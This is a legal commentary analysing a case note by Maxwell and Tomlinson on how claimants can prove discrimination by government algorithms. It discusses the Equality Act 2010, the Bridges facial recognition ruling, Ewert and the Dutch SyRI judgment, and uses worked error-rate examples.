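# Jack Maxwell and Joe Tomlinson on proving algorithmic discrimination in government decisions

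## The article's question and why discrimination by a government algorithm is hard to prove

*Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making* is a nine-page case note, a short scholarly commentary on a court decision, by Jack Maxwell and Joe Tomlinson. It was published in 2020 in the *Oxford University Commonwealth Law Journal*. At the time, Maxwell was Research Fellow in Public Law and Technology at the Public Law Project, a legal charity in London, and Tomlinson was the charity's Research Director and Senior Lecturer in Public Law at the University of York. They argue that after *Bridges*, a 2020 Court of Appeal decision about police facial recognition, a public body must take active steps to find and deal with the risk that its algorithm discriminates. They see *Bridges*, along with one Canadian and one Dutch decision, as part of a trend of courts putting the burden of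 testing such systems on government rather than the public.

Public bodies in the United Kingdom were already using algorithms for a good deal of routine work. The Home Office used them to process European Union citizens' applications to stay after Brexit. Police forces used them to map crime hot spots and estimate whether a particular person would offend, and some councils used them to process housing benefit claims. Any of these systems can treat a legally protected group worse or produce worse results for it, which Maxwell and Tomlinson call algorithmic discrimination. They prefer this term to "algorithmic bias" because it matches the language of the statute.

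Maxwell and Tomlinson describe two ways an algorithm can come to discriminate, using the example of software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime. First, the developers might train it mostly on people from one part of the country. Training picks out the factors that go with offending among those people, but elsewhere the same factors may have a weaker link with offending, no link, or even the opposite one, so the predictions there are less accurate. Second, the training data might come from years in which police watched Black and minority ethnic communities more closely than others. Offending in those communities then looks more common in the records, and the software will keep predicting more of it there, whether it uses race directly or something that tracks race, such as postcode.

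If the data is unrepresentative, comparing predictions with what actually happened ought to reveal a higher error rate for the neglected group. The same comparison can miss inherited inequality, which makes it harder to prove. If the outcome measured is later arrests, and the same police forces make those arrests, the predictions may look accurate for everyone.

### The law a claimant can use

An algorithm's results can be unfair without being unlawful. In *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) give the example of a lender whose software turns people down for owning an Android phone. That may well be unfair, but UK law does not protect people on the ground of income or spending habits. The *Equality Act 2010* has a closed list of nine protected characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability. Race includes colour, nationality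 and ethnic origin. Section 29 bans discrimination in services to the public and in the exercise of public functions. The Act's official notes give law enforcement and revenue collection as examples of public functions.

Direct discrimination, under section 13, means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The claimant need not show a hostile motive. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that a public body can still discriminate directly even if it deletes the characteristic from its data. Where a model relies on a feature that corresponds exactly to the characteristic, as statutory retirement age once did to sex, courts treat the feature as the characteristic itself. Postcode does not correspond exactly to race, so a crime model that relies on postcode would normally raise a question of indirect discrimination, while one that takes race as an input and scores people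 worse for it risks direct discrimination. The distinction matters because a public body can defend direct discrimination as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim only where the characteristic is age.

Indirect discrimination concerns rules that look neutral. Section 19 has four elements:

- The public body applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to the claimant which it also applies, or would apply, to people who do not share her characteristic.
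- The practice puts people who share the characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others.
- It puts the claimant herself at that disadvantage.
- The public body cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

Lady Hale, giving the Supreme Court's judgment in *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017), said that indirect discrimination law deals with "hidden barriers which are not easy to anticipate or to spot". Most algorithmic discrimination fits that description.

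Claims under the Equality Act 2010 have their own rule on the burden of proof, which determines which side loses when the evidence on a point is insufficient. Under section 136, the claimant must first establish facts from which a court "could decide, in the absence of any other explanation", that a contravention occurred. The burden then shifts to the defendant, and the court must find that a contravention occurred unless the defendant shows otherwise. According to the official notes to the Act, earlier legislation did not shift the burden in sex discrimination claims about public functions, or in race claims based on colour or nationality. On paper, the 2010 Act therefore made suing the state noticeably easier.

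The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act, requires a public authority to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between people who share a protected characteristic and people who do not. The duty concerns what the authority considered, so a claimant can win without proving that anyone suffered discrimination. Claimants enforce it by judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was good. An ordinary discrimination claim against a public body goes to the county court, within six months or another period the court thinks just and equitable. Section 113 of the Act leaves judicial review available for these claims too.

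### A claim against an imagined fraud model

In an invented case, a government department uses a model to score every benefit claim for risk of fraud, and suspends payment on any claim above a certain score while an officer investigates. Ana, a Portuguese national, has claimed honestly and goes seven weeks without payment. She suspects that the model works worse for foreign nationals and wants to bring a claim of indirect discrimination.

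She has to identify the practice and show that the department applied it to her. She may be unable to do even this if all she has is a letter about a "review", because a tip-off from a neighbour could have led to the same letter. In an earlier article for the Legal Action Group, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) observed that official secrecy makes it difficult for people to know whether they have been subject to an unlawful automated decision. The department could quickly check its own case log to see whether the model was involved. If it was, the rest of this step is easy, since the department scores people of every nationality.

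Group disadvantage is much harder to prove. Under *Essop*, a claimant must show that a practice disadvantages her group but not why, and she may use statistics to do so. This helps Ana, because she does not have to explain how the model works. But she does need rates for Portuguese nationals and for everyone else, and she cannot get them from her own experience.

To see why, suppose there are 1,000 honest claimants, of whom 100 are Portuguese. If the model wrongly stops 5 of the 100 Portuguese claimants and 45 of the other 900, the error rate is 5% in both groups and there is no group disadvantage. If it wrongly stops 15 of the 100 and still 45 of the 900, an honest Portuguese claimant is three times as likely to be wrongly stopped as any other honest claimant. Ana gets the same letter in either case. Finding others in her position helps less than one might expect, because if a support group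 found four more Portuguese nationals with the same story, the total of five would be consistent with both cases. She would still lack the total number of honest claimants in each group, and the figures for people who are not Portuguese and never contacted the support group.

The department might also dispute the comparison. Lady Hale said that the pool should generally include everyone the practice affects, which here could mean all claimants, not only the honest ones. Ana would then want suspension rates for all claimants as well as figures for wrongful suspensions among honest ones, which depend on how each investigation ended.

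The claimants in *Essop* had statistics because their employer, the Home Office, had commissioned a report on the skills test it required staff to pass before promotion to certain grades. The 2010 report, by the occupational psychology firm Pearn Kandola, found that the pass rate of ethnic minority candidates was 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, with a 0.1% likelihood of a gap like that arising by chance. Forty-nine employees then brought claims, and each knew they had taken the test and failed it. Ana, by contrast, has no such report and may not know about the model.

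Ana must next show that the practice put her individually at that disadvantage. In *Essop*, the court allowed an employer to argue that a particular candidate failed because he had not prepared or had gone to the wrong place. The department could similarly argue that Ana's form lacked a bank statement and that any system would have stopped it. To rebut that, she needs her score, the data used to produce it, and some explanation of what determined it.

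The department must prove justification. Preventing fraud is clearly a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about whether the model is proportionate, which depends on how much fraud it catches and whether a different threshold or model would catch about as much while stopping fewer honest people. But in a case about prison chaplains' pay, which the court decided together with *Essop*, Lady Hale kept the burden on the employer while adding that the claimant must challenge an assertion that nothing else could be done. Ana would find it difficult to propose a better model without having seen the existing one.

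Maxwell and Tomlinson say a proper assessment needs source code, training data, inputs and outputs, and explanations. In Ana's case, the department would hold the inputs, the outputs and the results of investigations, while the company that built the model might well hold the code and training data. The error rates for each group may not exist at all. If the department has never compared them, or does not record the characteristic in question, such as ethnicity, someone would first have to produce these decisive figures.

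### Three obstacles, and why section 136 does not remove them

Maxwell and Tomlinson write that people affected by such decisions tend to lack information, the expertise to assess an algorithm, and the resources to assess it or hire someone who can. In their Legal Action Group piece, they had suggested that information is lacking because officials fear that people will game a system they understand or that disclosure will hurt a supplier commercially, and sometimes because the records are poor. Researchers and advocacy groups rely on freedom of information requests and anecdotes, a slow method that may expose a fault only after it has affected thousands of people.

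A claimant can hire a statistician, who still cannot compute an error rate from a suspension letter. The claimant is also unlikely to win much in damages. Under section 119 of the Equality Act, the county court must consider other remedies before it awards damages for unintended indirect discrimination, and indirect discrimination by a fraud model would usually be unintended. A claimant who has lost seven weeks of benefit therefore has little reason to pay for a technical audit, however useful it would be to everyone else in her position.

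Section 138 of the Equality Act once let people who suspected discrimination seek information by putting formal questions to the other side. Brightmine's *Discrimination questionnaires* explains that in employment cases, the employer did not have to answer, but a tribunal could hold silence or an evasive reply against it. The *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* abolished this procedure from April 2014. People can still ask questions, and a court can still consider the questions and answers as part of the evidence.

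Maxwell and Tomlinson do not discuss section 136, which is odd in an article about who has to prove discrimination. The omission probably does little harm to their argument, because the burden of proof shifts only after the claimant has established her initial facts. The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021) shows how hard that can be. Mr Efobi, a postman who identified as black African and Nigerian and held computing qualifications, applied for more than 30 management and IT jobs within Royal Mail and got none of them. Royal Mail called none of the people who had rejected him as witnesses. The employment tribunal had no evidence of the successful candidates' race, and he lost. Lord Leggatt held that the claimant must first prove, on the balance of probabilities, facts from which a court could infer discrimination, and that at this stage the court cannot hold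 the employer's failure to give an explanation against it. A difference in status together with a difference in treatment indicates only a possibility of discrimination.

*Efobi* came a year after the article, but it confirmed how the courts had long read the rule. It was also a claim of direct discrimination, so it doesn't fit algorithms perfectly. For Ana, the initial facts would include the group disadvantage itself, which she cannot measure. General research showing that fraud models often perform worse with foreign nationals would help her, but a court following the reasoning in *Efobi* might well find that it establishes only a possibility.

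The court looks at all the evidence, including the defendant's, so any figures the department produced would help her case if they showed a gap. Lord Leggatt also left judges free to draw common-sense inferences from a witness's absence, and a judge might reason similarly about missing statistics, but would not be obliged to.

Section 136, the rule that shifts the burden of proof, addresses a different problem from the one algorithms create. Lord Leggatt explained that the burden shifts because the employer knows the reasons for a decision, while the claimant can see only how the employer behaved. When an algorithm makes or shapes the decision, the claimant usually cannot see the behaviour either, because it is a pattern across thousands of cases. In a claim of indirect discrimination, the public body already has to prove its justification under section 19, so section 136 helps the claimant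 less than it first appears to.

Maxwell and Tomlinson describe a dilemma for the courts over whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm for discrimination and prove the result. If the burden stays with the person affected, a public body is safest in court when it has measured nothing. If it passes to the government as soon as anyone complains, public bodies will have to disprove what Lord Leggatt called "a mere assertion of discrimination", which he thought unduly onerous for an employer. The question also combines two burdens that different parties could bear. Testing is work done on the system, preferably before it goes into use, while the burden of proof decides who loses a lawsuit. A court could require the government to test and still leave a claimant like Ana to prove that the model discriminated.

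## The duty to test: what the Court of Appeal decided in Bridges

Edward Bridges won his case against South Wales Police without producing the kind of figures Ana lacks. He is a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, and the campaign group Liberty supported his claim. He objected to the force's use of live facial recognition, software that compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. The Court of Appeal called this automated facial recognition (AFR) in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

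The force mounts cameras on a van or a pole. The software picks out each face, converts its features into numbers and compares them with the faces on the watchlist, giving each comparison a similarity score. A score above a set threshold produces an alert. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people the police are looking for but also produces more false positives, which are alerts that wrongly match a passer-by to a person on the watchlist. South Wales Police had 400 to 800 people on its watchlists and may have scanned around 500,000 faces over 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018.

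Bridges said the cameras had captured him twice, in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), he was not on a watchlist, and the force did not dispute that it had scanned him. He sought judicial review on grounds of privacy, data protection and the public sector equality duty. On equality, he argued that the force had never had due regard to the risk that the software misidentified women and people from Black, Asian and other minority ethnic backgrounds more often than others, though he did not allege that it actually did.

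### Why the absence of evidence was no defence

In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), a two-judge Divisional Court of the High Court dismissed the whole claim. The judges saw "an air of unreality" in the equality argument because nobody had shown that NeoFace Watch, the facial recognition software South Wales Police used, was biased, or that the force should have suspected bias when its trial of the software began in April 2017. Bridges's expert, the Michigan State University computer scientist Anil Jain, had explained that imbalanced training data can give such software a high error rate for a particular group. He could not comment on NeoFace Watch itself because he had no access to its training data. He added that a force that did not know what was in the training data would find it difficult to confirm whether its software was biased, and the judges answered that "the opposite is,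 of course, also true".

That answer helps Bridges more than the judges seem to have noticed. If nobody could tell either way, the force did not know how its software treated different groups, and the legal question was whether it had to find out.

In August 2020, the Court of Appeal unanimously held that it did. The judges accepted that there was no evidence of bias in this software, but said that relying on this was "to put the cart before the horse". The duty exists to stop public authorities from missing relevant information by accident. An authority that has never looked for bias will usually have no evidence of it, so the Divisional Court's approach would have excused the authorities that most needed the duty. Maxwell and Tomlinson write that this approach let government "blinker itself" to credible risks.

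The judges took their principles from *Bracking*, a 2013 Court of Appeal decision. An authority must consider equality rigorously and with an open mind before it adopts a policy. The duty continues for as long as the policy does, and the authority cannot delegate it. The authority must acquire any relevant material it lacks. How much it must do depends on the context. It must take reasonable steps to find out what it does not yet know, but the duty "does not require the impossible". The duty concerns process rather than outcome, so once the authority has properly considered the effect on equality, it decides for itself how much weight to give that effect.

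The history of the duty supports this reading. It grew out of the 1999 report of the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry, which examined the police investigation into the murder of a Black teenager and found institutional racism. Before Parliament acted on the report in 2000, an authority was liable only if someone could show that it had committed an unlawful act. The new duty required authorities to examine their own practices without waiting for such proof. The Divisional Court had in effect asked Bridges for something close to the old kind of proof.

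Maxwell and Tomlinson begin their account of the case with the force's equality impact assessment of April 2017, which Bridges criticised for considering only direct discrimination. This opening slightly misrepresents the appeal. His barrister, Dan Squires, never formally abandoned that criticism, but at the hearing he did not press it and concentrated on the force's continuing failure to find out about possible bias. This matters to other public bodies because, on the court's reasoning, the police would still have lost if they had written a better assessment in April 2017 but then tested nothing. The police were only running a trial, but the Court of Appeal said that the duty is the same in a trial, and that gathering information before or during one is, if anything, more important.

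### The human check

The police pointed to a human check, an officer's statistics and the manufacturer's assurances. For the human check, an officer compares the two photographs when the software produces an alert, and the police approach the passer-by only if the officer thinks the photographs match. The Divisional Court called this check "an important failsafe".

The Court of Appeal held that having a person check each alert could not discharge the equality duty, because the duty concerns what the police find out and consider, and such checks do not give them the error rate for each group. The judges added that people also make mistakes about identity, which is why criminal courts give juries special warnings about it. The force's December 2017 deployment illustrates this. Two of the ten alerts were false positives, and according to the judgment there was no intervention in one of those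 cases, which implies that there was one in the other.

Even a very good check can leave an inequality unchanged. If the software wrongly flags 20 women and 10 men from crowds of the same size, and the officer catches nine in ten of these mistakes, the police will stop two women and one man. The check spares most of the people wrongly flagged, but an innocent woman is still twice as likely to be stopped as an innocent man. The check also doesn't help when the software misses someone who is on the list.

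The court said that the check was "not material" to the duty as a matter of principle, which may be too broad. If the force had measured the error rates and found a gap, it could presumably have treated the check as a reason to carry on, since the authority decides how much weight to give such factors. But it could not rely on the check instead of measuring the error rates.

### The officer's statistics

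A police constable, Dominic Edgell, reviewed the 290 alerts from deployments after the 2017 Champions League final and up to June 2018.

| | Alerts | True matches | False positives | False positives as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| Total | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

Edgell also recorded ethnicity, listing 98.5% of the false positives and 98% of the true matches as "white north European". He concluded, "I have seen no bias based on either gender or ethnicity."

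He explained the apparently unfavourable gap between 82% and 66% by saying that a number of the women's false positives came mainly from two women on the watchlist whose generic features attract mistaken matches. The software supplier calls such a person a "lamb". His explanation would be a poor answer to a claim of indirect discrimination, because under *Essop* a claimant need not show why a practice disadvantages her group.

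But the gap does not prove bias either. The share of alerts that are false depends partly on how many wanted people walk past the camera. If the crowds contained more wanted men than wanted women, the men's alerts would include more true matches and so a smaller share of false ones, even if the software wrongly flagged innocent men and innocent women at the same rate.

Edgell could not work out that rate because he did not know how many men and women the cameras had scanned. Two invented crowds show how much the rate depends on those numbers. Both use his actual figures of 124 false positives for men and 84 for women.

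| Invented crowd | False positives per man scanned | False positives per woman scanned |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 men and 10,000 women | 1.24% | 0.84% |
| 15,000 men and 5,000 women | 0.83% | 1.68% |

Given the same alerts, the software wrongly flags men about one and a half times as often as women in the evenly split crowd, but women twice as often as men in the mostly male crowd. The two rates are equal when women make up about 40% of the crowd. The real crowds were much larger, so the real rates would be lower, but the ratio between the rates for men and women depends only on the crowd's mix.

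The ethnicity figures are even weaker. If 98.5% of 208 false positives were white, about three were not, and by the same arithmetic about two of the 82 true matches were not. The finding of no racial bias therefore rested on around five alerts for people who were not white. A high proportion of white faces among the false positives would also be expected if most passers-by were white.

The Divisional Court in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* had seen the problem. It quoted a criticism that a proper study would analyse match scores for both sexes "regardless of whether they generate alerts or not", but left the force to decide whether to investigate further. The Court of Appeal held that Edgell had been dealing with the wrong set of statistics, and added that he was not an expert on the technical side of the software.

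The police could not go back and count the people scanned by ethnicity, because the system protected privacy by almost immediately deleting the face of anyone who did not trigger an alert. The force kept the camera footage for 31 days, so it could perhaps have estimated the ethnic mix of a crowd from a sample, although staff would have had to guess strangers' ethnicity from film. The judges accepted that the police could not have obtained the information, but said that the software might still have an inbuilt bias, and that this "needs to be tested".

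So the force had to test in some other way, and the judges did not prescribe one. It could, for example, have tested the system without any data about the public by recruiting volunteers of known sex and ethnicity, putting some of them on a test watchlist, having them all walk past a camera and counting the errors in each group.

### The manufacturer's assurances

The police also relied on a witness statement from Paul Roberts, a senior employee of the group that makes NeoFace Watch. He said the manufacturer had trained the software on about as many women's faces as men's, and on faces from a broad mix of ethnic groups. He would not release the exact makeup, which was commercially sensitive. Jain replied that his statement was not enough to rule out bias.

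The Court of Appeal declined to choose between the two experts, saying this was not its role in a judicial review. It relied instead on the fact that the police had never tried to find out, either themselves or through an independent expert, whether the software was unacceptably biased. They had obtained Roberts's statement only in response to the lawsuit. The manufacturer's wish for secrecy "may be understandable", the judges said, but it did not enable the police to meet a duty they could not delegate.

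Commercial confidentiality is a weaker excuse than the argument in court suggested. Jain treated statistics about the training data as the minimum needed to confirm bias, and Maxwell and Tomlinson repeat his view without questioning it. But a tester can measure whether error rates differ with only the software, which the force already had, and a suitable set of faces. Training data would help to explain a bias, but balanced data would not rule one out, since software trained on equal numbers of men and women can still make more mistakes with one sex. As long as its licence allowed testing, the force could have done a good deal of it without learning any of the manufacturer's secrets.

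### The authors' three lessons

Maxwell and Tomlinson draw three lessons from the judgment. Public bodies have a positive duty to identify and address algorithmic discrimination, courts may look closely at whether they have done so, and contracting the work out does not remove the duty.

The judgment clearly supports a positive duty to test. Maxwell and Tomlinson link this duty to the general duty of inquiry in the *Tameside* case, and say that it applies at least where there is a credible risk of discrimination. The word "address" goes further than the judgment. An authority that discovers a gap must take it seriously, but the duty to have due regard lets it weigh the gap against other considerations, and section 149 does not itself oblige it to close the gap. Maxwell and Tomlinson also write that the duty puts the burden of "testing for and establishing" discrimination on government. In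 *Bridges* the police had to test, but nobody had to establish whether the software discriminated.

Later judges have been cautious about how far the duty to gather information extends. In 2025, in *R (DM) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a case about the families of child refugees, the Court of Appeal called the passage in *Bridges* about trials "rather opaque". It was inclined to think that facial recognition needed ongoing monitoring because of "its inherent nature and/or its novelty", but left the point open. Solicitors Journal's *RR v London Borough of Enfield* reports that the Court of Appeal held that section 149 creates no freestanding duty to monitor, and so reversed a finding that a council had breached the section by not monitoring its housing allocation statistics. In 2026 the High Court rejected a similar complaint about accommodation for LGBT+ asylum seekers, according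 to Solicitors Journal's *ACN v Secretary of State*.

None of those cases was about software, and they leave the duty to test a new facial recognition system intact. But if novelty triggers the duty to keep monitoring, a department that has run the same fraud model for ten years could argue that using it is now routine administration. The better view is probably that the nature of the technology matters more than its age, because staff handling one case at a time cannot see a difference in error rates between groups, however long they have used the model. The 2026 challenge to the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy did not settle this question because it concerned Convention rights (Page 2026, *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*).

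The lesson about close scrutiny is less certain. Normally an authority decides how far to investigate, and a court intervenes only if that decision was unreasonable. Maxwell and Tomlinson suggest that the court in *Bridges* applied an "arguably more stringent test", because it found that the police had "not done all that they reasonably could". Elsewhere in the judgment, however, the court required only reasonable steps. The two standards could lead to different results. A force that tested its software on 200 volunteers might well have taken reasonable steps without having done all that it reasonably could, if it could have afforded a test on 2,000.

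The court in *Bridges* did not have to choose between the two standards, because the police had not tested the software for bias at all and would have failed both. The judges expressed only a hope that other forces would satisfy themselves that "everything reasonable which could be done had been done". They did look hard at the quality of the officer's statistics, which supports Maxwell and Tomlinson. But they refused to decide between Jain and Roberts, which suggests that a force with a competent independent test would be unlikely to lose just because a claimant's expert preferred another method.

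Maxwell and Tomlinson acknowledge that a new kind of algorithm would present a harder case if similar systems had no record of discrimination. They think the reasoning in *Bridges* arguably supports demanding expert analysis there too. The purpose of the duty supports this, since it exists to catch what an authority might overlook. But the court relied partly on Jain's evidence that facial recognition software can be biased, and a claimant without comparable evidence would have a weaker case.

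Maxwell and Tomlinson's view on contracting out is well supported, since the court said explicitly that the duty is non-delegable. The ruling binds the public body but gives it no new power over its supplier. A police force that wants test results or access to training data has to negotiate for them, preferably before it signs the contract, or buy from someone else.

### What Bridges did not have to prove, and what he did not win

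In a claim of indirect discrimination, Bridges would have had to prove that the software put both the group and him personally at a disadvantage. As far as the judgment shows, it had never led to him being wrongly stopped, and no one had figures on how it affected the group. Under the equality duty, he needed only credible evidence that this kind of software can be biased, and evidence that the police had not made reasonable inquiries about theirs.

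This would help Ana a great deal. General research on fraud models and foreign nationals would probably not shift the burden of proof after *Efobi*, but under the equality duty it could be enough to require the department to investigate.

But she would win less. The Court of Appeal did not find that the software discriminated, and said in its press summary that there was no clear evidence of racial or sex bias. The remedy was a declaration that the police had failed to comply with the duty before and during their use of the technology. The parties agreed that this was enough, and the judges adopted the wording the police had proposed. They did not order the force to stop using the software, test it or publish any results, and Bridges received no damages. He also won on privacy and data protection, and the declaration covered those grounds too. Ana could get a similar declaration against the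 department and still receive no compensation for her seven weeks without benefit.

Megan Goulding of Liberty made a related point to other lawyers the following year. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2021), she called the ruling a "robust defence" of the duty, but also listed "limits still to PSED" (the public sector equality duty) and pointed to claims of direct and indirect discrimination. The duty might not stop a force that tested its software properly, learned that it wrongly flags women twice as often as men, gave the matter serious thought and carried on using it. A woman wrongly flagged by the software would have to sue for indirect discrimination, and the force's test results would be her best evidence if she could get them.

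## Who bears the uncertainty: the Canadian and Dutch cases and the duties to disclose

Test results help a claimant only if they exist and she can obtain them. When they don't exist, a court has to decide which side loses because the results are missing. Maxwell and Tomlinson compare *Bridges* with a Canadian case about prisoners and a Dutch case about welfare fraud, and see a trend across all three towards making the government bear the uncertainty.

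### Ewert and the prison risk scores

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a Supreme Court of Canada case, Jeffrey Ewert, who is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess prisoners. One measures psychopathy, and the others estimate the risk of further violent or sexual offences. The developers had built and tested the tools on mostly non-Indigenous people. Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and the service had never checked that the scores were as accurate for Indigenous prisoners. It still considered such scores when it set his security classification, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole.

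A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this was a rule about record-keeping, so the service only had to record the score correctly. Two of the nine judges agreed. The other seven held that the score itself was information, and that the service had to take reasonable steps to find out whether the score predicted anything.

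Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought that the tools probably worked differently to some degree for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the difference was tolerable or serious. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because nobody had shown that the tools were likely to produce false results. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, holding that Ewert had to prove that the service had not taken all reasonable steps. In practice, that might mean showing "some reason" for the service to doubt the scores, but he did not have to show that they were wrong.

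There was plenty of reason to doubt the tools. Ewert first complained in April 2000. The service admitted that questions remained and said it would get an outside opinion, but never did. It closed his complaint in 2005, saying a review was under way. The trial judge found no evidence that it ever completed the research. It had studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, so it knew how to look into the problem. Maxwell and Tomlinson call research on the disputed tools "eminently feasible", which is stronger than the judgment's "though challenging, would have been feasible". The majority held that if the service wished to keep using the tools, it had to research whether and how far they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners.

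All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, which Maxwell and Tomlinson do not mention. On liberty and security, he had to show that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection with predicting reoffending, and uncertainty about their accuracy was not enough. On equality, the evidence established a risk that the tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but not that they overestimated the danger those prisoners posed or that harsher treatment followed. The duty of accuracy covers mistakes in either direction (the majority pointed out that a tool that underestimates risk endangers the public), but the equality claim required proof of mistakes that harmed Indigenous prisoners.

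This omission matters in an article about proving discrimination because, in the one claim that depended on such proof, the missing research counted against Ewert, even though the prison service had failed to do it. He received a declaration that the service had breached its statutory duty. The declaration did not invalidate any decision about him, and the court did not restore an earlier order that had barred the service from using his scores.

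### SyRI and the secret risk model

The Dutch system, *Systeem Risico Indicatie* or SyRI, combined records from bodies such as councils, the tax authority and benefits agencies to pick out people worth investigating for fraud. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court counted 17 categories of permitted data and found it hard to imagine any personal data they left out. The model gave points for each risk indicator, and a score above a threshold produced a potential hit. If analysts confirmed it, the ministry issued a risk report, which it could keep for two years without telling the person concerned.

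Civil society organisations challenged the legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The government accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, so the dispute was about whether the interference was necessary and proportionate. The government described the model as a simple decision tree with validated indicators, but would not disclose either because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges called the refusal "a deliberate choice" and said they could not check the government's description.

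The judges took the same approach to discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would make biased links based on low socio-economic status or an immigration background. They could not assess whether the legislation sufficiently neutralised that risk, because nobody outside the government could examine the model. Analysts did check for false positives, but how they made the final selection was also secret. The court therefore held that the legislation contained too few safeguards.

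Maxwell and Tomlinson conclude that once the claimants had made a credible allegation of discrimination, the government had to show that it had removed or reduced the risk. That is nearly right, but The Hague District Court left the government another option. It objected to secrecy without "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight", so review by an independent body with full access to the model might have satisfied the court, even if the public never saw the model. The court also objected to the quantity of data and to the lack of independent review before each project, and it did not say whether the risk of discrimination would have been decisive alone.

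The claimants won more than Bridges or Ewert did, because the court held that the provisions governing SyRI had no binding effect on them or the people they represented. But the court refused to order the government to disclose the risk models, so the judgment left open whether SyRI had discriminated. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the ruling became final without a higher court examining its reasoning.

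### Three burdens and a possible trend

The word "burden" can mean the work of investigating a system, the task of presenting evidence, or the risk of losing if the court remains unsure. The three cases differed in who bore these burdens.

| Case | Who had to investigate the system? | Who had to produce evidence? | Who had to persuade the court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridges* | The police | Bridges on the general risk of bias, the police on their inquiries | Bridges, that the police had breached the equality duty |
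| *Ewert* | The prison service | Ewert on the reasons for doubt, the service on what it had done about them | Ewert, on the statutory duty and on both constitutional claims |
| SyRI | The court did not say | The government, on how the model worked and what safeguards applied | The government, that the interference with private life was justified |

*Bridges* and *Ewert* required the public body to investigate, and the Dutch case required the government to produce verifiable evidence. None of the cases clearly moved the burden of persuasion. Ewert himself bore it throughout, and the Dutch government already had to justify interfering with private life. Maxwell and Tomlinson cite two UK Supreme Court cases, *Quila* and *Kiarie*, on the burden of proof under the Human Rights Act. In *Quila*, the Home Secretary had to justify refusing marriage visas to people under 21 and failed to do so.

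These differences could change the result. A department that tested its fraud model carefully but showed nobody the results might have done what *Ewert* requires, yet it would have had serious trouble before the Dutch court. Publishing the model without ever testing it would answer much of that court's criticism, but the department could still lose under *Bridges*.

Maxwell and Tomlinson describe the trend in two ways. When they introduce the foreign cases, they say that courts are making public bodies bear the burden of "proving algorithmic discrimination". This goes too far, because neither *Bridges* nor *Ewert* required the public body to prove anything about discrimination, and Ewert lost his equality claim for lack of proof. In their conclusion, they describe the burden as one of "testing and reviewing" algorithms, which fits *Bridges* and *Ewert* well and the Dutch case loosely.

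Maxwell and Tomlinson treat the variety of statutes and legal systems as a strength. They have a point, since judges working from unrelated rules all refused to accept missing evidence as reassurance. But the variety also makes the reasoning harder to apply in another country. *Ewert* depended on a statute about prisoners' information and on Parliament's instruction that prison policies respond to the needs of Indigenous people. The SyRI ruling came from a trial court, and the government had conceded the interference with private life. An English court would not have to follow either decision. Because the Human Rights Act gives effect to the same Article 8, Ana might still borrow the Dutch argument and ask the department to justify using a model that nobody outside can check.

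Three decisions in just over two years is also a small sample. Maxwell and Tomlinson do not say how they chose them, and they discuss no case in which a challenge to an algorithm failed for lack of evidence. The decisions show that courts can make government responsible for testing, but give little indication of how often courts do so.

### A new algorithm with no record

In both *Bridges* and *Ewert*, experts already had reason to worry about tools of that kind. Maxwell and Tomlinson lean towards requiring expert analysis even for systems too new to have a record of such concerns, but they leave open a less demanding alternative, in which courts would match their scrutiny to how risky such systems appear.

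They do not apply *Ewert* to this question, though it is relevant. Its threshold of "some reason" for doubt seems to favour lighter review, since a new system might give no reason for doubt. But much of the doubt about the tools in *Ewert* came from how the developers had built them and whose data they had used, and a public body can ask about that before a system produces its first result. If Ana's department had trained its model on past fraud investigations, and officers had investigated foreign nationals more than others, the department would have a reason to test the model straight away.

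Lighter review is also somewhat circular, because a system that nobody has tested will usually appear to carry little risk. But full expert analysis of every scoring spreadsheet would be excessive, and the Supreme Court of Canada required all reasonable steps, "not all possible steps". A workable compromise might be for departments to compare error rates between groups for any system that can stop someone's benefit, and to bring in experts if they find a gap or cannot make the comparison.

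### How far must an official inquire?

Maxwell and Tomlinson regard the difficulty of proving that a government algorithm is unlawful as "an old problem in a new guise". They look to courts instead of drafting a statute, and ask them to develop existing duties to gather information, disclose it and justify decisions. These duties also apply beyond discrimination. For example, a fraud model might wrongly flag people whose wages vary from week to week, and irregular pay is not a protected characteristic.

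The general duty of inquiry comes from the *Tameside* case of 1976. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, but the education secretary ordered it to proceed with a plan for comprehensive schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could manage the selection without the teachers.

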